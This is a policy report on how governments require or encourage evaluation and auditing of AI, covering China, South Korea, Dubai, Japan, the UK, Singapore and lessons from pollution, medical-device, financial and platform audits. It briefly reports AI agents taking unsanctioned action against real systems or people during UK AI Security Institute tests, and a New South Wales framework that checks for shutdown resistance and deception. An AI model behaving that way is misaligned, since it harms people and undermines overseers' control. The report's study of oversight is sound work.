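Legal requirements for outside evaluation of AI, like those in Illinois and the EU, appear to be uncommon elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have no frontier developer of their own, including Japan, India, Brazil, the UK and the EU. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI, only six of which are in binding law. Ninety of the 136 involve self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice.

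### What the count can show

The researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and coded only primary texts, including statutes, national strategies and unpassed bills. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to such models. In total, 101 documents qualified.

Each record normally covered one section of a document. A provision counted as evaluation only if it required someone to measure or check something and specified what. A duty to hold an annual audit didn't count if the text didn't specify what the auditor should examine. AI tools did much of the extraction and helped to translate from Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

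This method gives a sentence in a strategy paper the same weight as a section of a statute, and New South Wales accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions, so the figures don't mean that a developer has a 22% chance of facing an outside evaluator. The sample also leaves out the United States, China, and rules on narrower tools, such as New York City's bias audits. It covers a single point in time, so it can't show a trend.

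The paper by Schwab and colleagues is still strong evidence that outside evaluation isn't yet a common legal duty. It identifies only two binding provisions that require an evaluation from the model's developer: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the developer's own staff carry it out, and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. Article 30 may not impose such a duty, however. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU does, and the article's official heading, as given by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), begins with "Support for verification and certification".

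A trend towards compulsory evaluation is clearer in bills than in laws. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills with binding duties, and in Nigeria and Kenya a regulator would accredit AI auditors. None of the four bills had passed by the end of July. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

Governments have been quicker to create their own evaluators. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed 24 countries by a different method, also found that most were better prepared in institutions than in evaluation, verification and accountability.

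### China: tests before a public launch

In China, generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before the public can use them. They must also complete filing, a form of registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). China has no comprehensive AI law, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so these duties rest on the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China.

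*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the Measures don't cover internal research and use. They probably wouldn't cover the hiring tool from the earlier sections either, because it ranks applicants for an employer and doesn't generate content for the public. A chatbot that gave the public careers advice might well need to file.

The company behind that chatbot would start with its training data. Under the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the company samples each source before collecting data from it. It can't use a source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection and applies the same limit.

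The company then prepares material for testing the model:

| Material | Minimum size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | Find prohibited content |
| Questions likely to provoke risky content | 2,000 | Test what the chatbot generates |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 | Test whether it refuses them |
| Questions it should answer | 500 | Test whether it refuses too much |

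The last set includes questions on China's political system, beliefs and history, so a chatbot that refuses every sensitive question can't pass. The company must update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly.

At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. Eight of these concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and most of the rest cover commercial violations and harm to individuals' rights. The assessment therefore enforces political censorship as well as safety. The list has no separate entry for helping someone build a biological weapon or for loss of human control, two of the dangers that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must always consider.

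A chatbot can also achieve a high overall pass rate while failing every question on one risk. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 on each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. If 50 of the 2,000 deal with gender discrimination, and the chatbot gives a discriminatory answer to all 50 but passes the rest, its pass rate is 97.5%. It could fail every question on four risks with 50 questions each and still reach 90%. A minimum pass rate for each risk would prevent this.

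The company may do all of this testing itself. The 2023 draft of these rules, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, applies both to companies that assess themselves and to those that "entrust" the work to a third party. The final standard offers its methods to third-party evaluators as a reference, but it doesn't require anyone to hire one.

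### What Chinese officials check

The company submits its assessment report when it files. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this process as a formal government review before release. An unfavourable result matters much more than under most of the schemes in the earlier sections because the company can't lawfully launch a covered service without completing the process.

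Officials can use the assessment methods in the standard's appendix. For training data, these mostly involve checking records. The assessor picks at least 10% of the company's records on data sources and confirms that the company rejected every source above the 5% limit. For data the company collected itself, the assessor samples at least 1,000 items to see whether the company recorded where they came from, then checks 100 of those for material whose owners had forbidden collection. The company fails a requirement if it misses any of the expected results. The appendix is only for reference, so officials may do more or less than this.

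Companies that build on another firm's model can register through a simpler process. By the end of 2024, 105 services using third-party AI interfaces had done so, according to Wang, Zhao and Cao (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. By April 2025, 346 services had completed algorithm filing, according to *AI Identity* (2026). CAC periodically publishes lists of filed services, such as the one for September and October 2025 recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2025). These lists show which services completed the process, but not how well they did in the tests.

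The standard calls for another in-house assessment after an important update to the model. This gives the company a good deal of discretion, because it decides both whether an update is important and whether the new version passes.

### How a recommended standard became the yardstick

The "T" in GB/T marks a Chinese standard as recommended, not mandatory. In practice, a company that wants to file has little reason to ignore this one. The 2024 technical document that preceded it, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (AGORA), already directed providers to follow its assessment chapter when filing and to submit the results. The new standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025, expressly supports filing, testing and evaluation.

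The standard gives officials a basis for judging the reports they receive. A company could try to show in some other way that its chatbot is safe, but it would have to persuade the same officials who can delay its launch. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) calls the standard a "de facto compliance benchmark", and *Boiling the Frog* (2026) lists it among the requirements a provider must meet.

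Unlike the EU's harmonised standards, the Chinese standard gives no presumption of conformity, so a company that meets every figure in it still depends on the officials' judgement.

It is uncertain how strictly the standard is applied. In a note, the editor of the English translation questions whether the more stringent measures are enforceable when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Many of those developers helped write the standard, which lists 41 drafting organisations, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud, as well as universities and state bodies. The standard is therefore more open about who drafted it than the EU's AI committee, which doesn't reveal who its experts work for.

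*Boiling the Frog* reports that China's standards body is developing a mandatory standard on the security of AI agents, so China may soon rely less on recommended standards.

### South Korea: a duty to try

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its strictest rules on uses of AI apply to "high-impact" systems, which operate in a listed area and could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the listed areas include medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, school assessment and decisions on jobs or loans.

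The hiring tool would therefore probably count as high-impact. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, its provider would have to:

- write and carry out a risk management plan
- put measures in place to explain the system, including an overview of its training data
- plan how to protect users
- ensure human oversight
- keep documents on safety and reliability.

A draft of the implementing decree, as described by Chambers, would also require the company to publish on its website the main points of its risk and user-protection measures and the name of the person in charge. None of these duties requires an outside examiner or sets a minimum shortlisting rate for women.

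The Act encourages certification without requiring it. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, quotes the rule that providers of high-impact AI should "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance". A provider could probably comply by looking into certification and recording why it decided against it. Businesses likewise must only "endeavor" to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights.

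Companies that go further gain an advantage in selling to the government. Shin & Kim report that public buyers must give priority to high-impact products that have been assessed for their effects on rights. Under Article 30, as enacted in January 2025, public bodies give similar preference to certified products. If the hospital group were a public body choosing between two equally good hiring tools, a certificate could decide the contract. A company that sells only to private employers gets no comparable benefit.

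The state has since added to this incentive. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a planned procedure for confirming which AI products public buyers should consider first. The amendments took effect on 21 July, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). If officials accept certification as evidence in that procedure, it could become hard for government suppliers to avoid.

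The threat of punishment is much weaker. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, according to *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026). The government promised a grace period of at least one year before imposing any fines, which is due to end in January 2027. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked for an extension because detailed criteria were still unsettled, according to *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026). The government had not announced a decision.

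The employers' concern about the criteria is reasonable. Lee notes that the definition of high-impact AI remains unclear and that 98% of 101 start-ups in a December 2025 survey did not feel ready to comply. She still recommends phasing in enforcement, with higher fines, rather than extending the grace period. That seems better, since the government could start with duties that are already clear, such as publicly naming a contact person, and wait to enforce the rest until companies can tell whether the rules apply to them.

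Legislators may also give the state a larger role. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the government designate and manage models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Another would require security reviews before public bodies use AI.

### Borrowed powers in Dubai, Japan and Australia

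The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws, has gone further than South Korea on certification. Schwab and colleagues call its 2026 framework the most explicit system of third-party certification in their sample. The framework is based on Regulation 10 of the Centre's data-protection rules. The data protection commissioner could already accredit certification bodies, and the framework applies that power to AI.

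Certifiers under the framework check duties set outside it, such as the condition in the Centre's 2023 Data Protection Regulations that people keep control of a system. This quickly gave certifiers some official standing, because nobody had to create a new regulator. But the framework covers only one district, and a data protection commissioner has no obvious expertise in judging whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

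Other governments use their power as buyers to require assessment. Japan's 2026 guideline on procuring generative AI requires suppliers to undergo testing and conformity assessment, with another check after a major model update. The guideline applies only to companies selling to the government. New South Wales requires its agencies to use an assessment framework that checks for resistance to being shut down and signs of deception in an AI system.

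A supplier can avoid these rules by not selling to the government, so the rules are weaker than a law that covers the whole market. But they let officials refuse to buy a product without first proving that anyone broke the law.

### Britain: building a profession first

The UK has no general requirement for outside evaluation and is trying to develop a market for it instead. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance (its term for checking whether AI systems are trustworthy), the government proposed a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework as steps towards certifying the professionals who do this work. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It put professional certification ahead of accrediting firms, partly because accreditation bodies need settled standards to assess firms against.

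This order makes some sense, because New York City required bias audits without setting qualifications for auditors, and many of the results contained basic errors. But trained evaluators will also need clients, as in California.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It is one of the few evaluators that measure how much a model adds to a person's existing abilities, for instance with a weapon. But it has no statutory mandate and tests only what companies choose to submit.

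The institute's experience is also a reason to check evaluators' competence. In July 2026 it disclosed 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during tests. A small private firm with less secure equipment might do worse, or might not notice such actions. A certification scheme for AI evaluators should therefore cover how they contain the models they test, as well as whether they can design a good test.

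The government's 2026 risk toolkit for public-sector AI is a more modest step, under which project teams use testers "independent from the AI project team". Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it doesn't specify how independent the testers must be, so a colleague in the same department might qualify. The toolkit could do more for the private market if it reserved testing of the riskiest systems for people outside the department.

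### Singapore: tools and paid testers

Singapore publishes voluntary testing methods for AI. Its AI Verify framework includes both process checks and technical tests, and Schwab and colleagues single it out for naming specific attacks that testers should try. A 2026 starter kit covers applications built on large language models. Either one gives a company a more concrete test plan than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but the company has no duty to publish the results or act on them.

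In 2025 Singapore's government-founded AI Verify Foundation also ran a trial of outside testing, pairing 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers found that ready-made test data seldom suited a particular application, so they often had to create their own. Checking only the final output could miss faults in the steps that led to it. Many testers used another AI model to grade the answers, and they had to compare its grades with human judgements before relying on them.

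Applying these lessons to the hiring tool would mean testing it with realistic applications for hospital jobs instead of a general set of CVs. The tester would also check how the tool interpreted each CV. If it treated a maternity break as a gap in qualifications, the tester might not be able to tell from the final ranking alone why women did badly.

The pilot showed that companies and testers could work together on real products, and Singapore followed it with an ongoing sandbox that matches more companies with testers. It didn't show that testing prevented harm, or how many companies would pay for testing without official encouragement. The participants volunteered, so they were probably more careful than average.

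Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI leaves room for stronger rules by proposing a baseline set of required safety tests and, eventually, accreditation for testers. The sandbox could help officials decide which tests belong in that baseline if participants report the tests that found nothing useful as well as the successes.

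## What other industries show about auditors paid by those they audit

A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can hire a different one after a critical report, so the evaluator has a reason to be lenient even if its fee doesn't depend on what it finds. The bans on result-based fees in Illinois, California and the proposed FRONTIER Act don't remove that reason.

Nobody has measured how much this distorts AI evaluations. The best evidence on the problem comes from pollution audits in India.

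### The Gujarat experiment

In the state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The system dates from 1996 and has safeguards that most AI laws lack. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, and a firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator can also decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

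These safeguards didn't produce honest reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing readings instead of taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits. For two years, 240 plants kept the ordinary system, and 233 randomly chosen plants had a reformed one:

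- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The results imply roughly these shares of readings above the legal limit:

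| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the re-checks | 44% | 39% |
| According to the auditors | 16% | 33% |

Auditors in the ordinary system reported only about a third as many violations as the re-checks found. Many of their readings were suspiciously close to the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell just below it, compared with 19% of the re-checks.

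The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the experiment.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less water pollution. The fall in air pollution and the rise in the share of readings within the limit were both too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of the 0.21 difference, which shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings.

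The experiment can't show which reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Testing each reform separately would have required more plants. The reforms also depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business.

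The evidence on the bonuses, which started a year after the other changes, is weaker. When they began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend and to the other plants. The bonuses probably caused the rise, but something else could have changed at the same time.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to plants across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor and plants pay a fixed price. So the approach is practical on a large scale, but its adoption doesn't show that the audits have stayed accurate.

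### Could AI regulators copy Gujarat?

New York City's bias audits would be the easiest to reform this way, because many employers need one and the auditors all calculate the same ratios. The city could assign auditors at random, charge employers a fixed fee and recalculate a fifth of the audits from the original data. That should catch many of the errors that researchers found in published audits. But these changes wouldn't affect employers who never get an audit. In Gujarat, more than a quarter of the plants filed no report in the first year, and the reforms didn't change that.

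Frontier AI evaluations are harder to re-check than the Gujarat audits, where the colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and by the same methods. If two competent teams test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, one may succeed only because it writes better prompts. A bonus for matching the re-check could then penalise the better team. A second evaluator could instead rerun the first team's saved tests, which would expose invented results but not badly designed tests.

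AI evaluators also have very few clients. An evaluator with three equally large clients would lose a third of its income if one left, whereas an accounting firm with 500 would lose 0.2%. Random assignment would stop a developer from dismissing its evaluator, but the evaluator's staff might still hope to work for the developer later. There are also few qualified evaluators, and some already advise the companies they would assess. Developers would probably also object to being assigned an evaluator that had just seen a rival's trade secrets.

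Central payment avoids most of these difficulties. Developers could pay into a common fund and still have some say over who evaluates them, though an evaluator would still have a reason to please whoever selected it. Brundage and colleagues want the field to urgently explore alternative payment models. They also recommend standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

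Accurate reports probably reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. In Illinois, by contrast, the state normally gets only a redacted copy of the audit report, so even an honest auditor might have less effect.

### What TÜV Rheinland missed

The breast implant manufacturer mentioned earlier, the French company PIP, used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV assessed PIP's quality system and the design file for its implants. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP : la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*, TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 and found no breach.

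PIP had been using an unapproved silicone gel since October 2002. Its staff hid the gel whenever they learned an audit was coming, but they didn't falsify the purchase records for the approved gel. Those records showed that PIP bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department but didn't follow up this discrepancy. The French medical products agency discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010.

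PIP went into liquidation that month, so patients and distributors sued TÜV. A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a German patient's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but they had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left liability to national law. Germany's Bundesgerichtshof (2020) later held that German law doesn't rule out patients' claims against a notified body.

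TÜV argued that its job was to check samples of PIP's procedures. It said comparing gel purchases with production would have been complex, since PIP bought many materials and kept stocks. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, rejected this argument. It agreed with the Aix court that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit, and that a simple question to the gel's supplier would also have exposed the fraud.

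The same judgment cancelled the award of damages and sent that part of the case to a court in Lyon. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two more rulings from 2024 that a certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have revealed the defect.

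In the PIP case, the courts based their decisions on the evidence TÜV missed, though people often cite the case as an example of what happens when companies pay their certifiers. PIP's fees may have made TÜV less curious, but an auditor paid by the government could also have missed the fraud if it announced its visits and didn't compare purchases with production.

AI auditors could make similar comparisons. For example, a developer that claims to have run 10,000 safety tests should have computing logs consistent with that number. But developers often control those logs, whereas PIP couldn't alter its supplier's records. Surprise visits would help less with a model than with a factory, but an auditor could ask without notice for all the records from a particular day.

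EU law now requires unannounced audits of makers of higher-risk medical devices. In July 2026 TÜV-Verband warned in *Medizinprodukte* that changes proposed by the European Commission would largely abolish these audits. The association represents companies that earn money from them, but the PIP case supports its argument.

### Financial audit after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for it, so Andersen risked losing a lot of income if it disputed the accounts.

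Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the executives, now hires them. Auditors may not sell their audit clients certain other services, such as designing financial information systems. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, though the firm can stay indefinitely. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted to make companies change audit firms too, but Congress didn't require it.

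The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds most of its work, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects.

The inspections seem to have improved audits. Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing auditors in countries that let the board inspect them with auditors in countries that didn't. Those the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Countries that allow inspections may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

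In 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the board still found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The share across all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors focus on risky ones.

Limits on consulting would be the easiest of these reforms to copy in AI, since they don't require agreement on how to measure a model's safety. Rotation would be harder because a small evaluator might have only one person who could lead a given audit. Apollo Research's whole team at OpenAI, for example, is six people.

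A bigger problem for an inspection board is that its inspectors would often have only their own opinions about which tests an AI evaluator should have run, whereas financial inspectors can compare an auditor's work with detailed standards. The board would also compete with evaluators and developers for the same few experts. Brundage and colleagues want their proposed "auditor of auditors" to be able to revoke accreditation. This body could start with checks that need less judgement, such as whether the evaluator kept its test records and disclosed its other income from the developer.

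### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison to frontier AI, because it requires audits of a small number of very large technology companies. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers duties such as handling illegal content, explaining recommendations and reducing risks to society.

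The platform chooses its auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit. The platform must change auditors after ten consecutive years. If the result isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. The European Commission gets the full report even if the public version has redactions.

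Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work, with EY auditing Meta and Google. FTI Consulting audited X, and the specialist firm Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. The auditors generally found that platforms met most of the duties examined but broke some, which shows that auditors chosen and paid by a company will sometimes criticise it in public. The big accounting firms have thousands of other clients, so criticising one was probably easier for them than it would be for a small AI evaluator.

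The overall verdicts reveal little, because a single negative finding makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with one failing can therefore get the same verdict as one with twenty.

Critics have objected more to what the auditors counted as compliance. The law uses vague terms such as "reasonable" and "effective", and auditors often relied on the platforms' own definitions of them. For risks to society, many auditors checked whether the platform had a process for assessing the risk but didn't test whether its measures worked. The Illinois audit has a similar weakness. Changing who pays the auditors wouldn't solve this problem, because even an auditor appointed by the Commission would need a definition of "effective".

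Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), before the Act passed, that auditors could become too close to a handful of powerful platforms. The first audit reports don't establish whether that has happened. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, came from an investigation it opened before any of these audits were finished.

### Grading independence when auditors use AI

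The reforms in these industries concern people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander, whose three grades for independence appeared earlier, also grade the auditor's technology.

Under a September 2026 proposal, an auditor gets a 0 for technology if its AI tools use the same model family, software and safeguards as the audited system. Using a different version of the model gets it a 1, and using a different model and toolchain from another vendor gets it a 2. To get a 3, the auditor must share no AI component with the system, for example by using ordinary software whose results anyone can reproduce. If either side won't disclose which model it uses, the grade can't exceed 1.

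Even AI tools from different vendors can make the same mistakes. If the errors of n tools have a correlation of ρ, the tools are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent tools. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text, so the figure for audits could differ.

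They then estimated how often various audits would find and report a fault that the audited system had missed. The last column gives the result for whichever of four types of fault the audit handled worst:

| Audit | Control | Technology | Evidence | Overall grade | Faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same AI model family | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm paid by the company, same AI model family | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
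| Internal team, separate technology | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm paid by the company, separate technology | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 77.3% |
| Firm appointed by a regulator, separate technology | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 85.9% |

These percentages are calculated from assumptions, not measurements. One is that an outside firm paid by the company reports 90% of the faults it finds, while a firm appointed by a regulator reports all of them, so changing who appoints the auditor adds less than nine percentage points in the last two rows.

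The Gujarat results suggest that a 90% reporting rate could be far too optimistic. If an outside firm reported only 35% of the faults it found, roughly the ratio in Gujarat's ordinary system, the 77.3% in the table would fall to about 30%. The comparison is rough, because some Gujarat auditors probably never took the measurements, and an AI evaluator with a public reputation may be more careful. But it suggests that who appoints and pays the auditor could matter much more than the model implies.

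The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so it also leaves out useful information. An audit with a 2 in every category would find and report 45.8% of faults in the worst case, fewer than the internal team with separate technology would, although that team's overall grade is only 1. A buyer should ask for all three grades.

Ghanem and Al-Bander plan to test their assumptions by planting known faults in AI systems and counting how many each kind of audit detects. To learn about leniency as well, they would need auditors who believed that a critical report might lose them a client.
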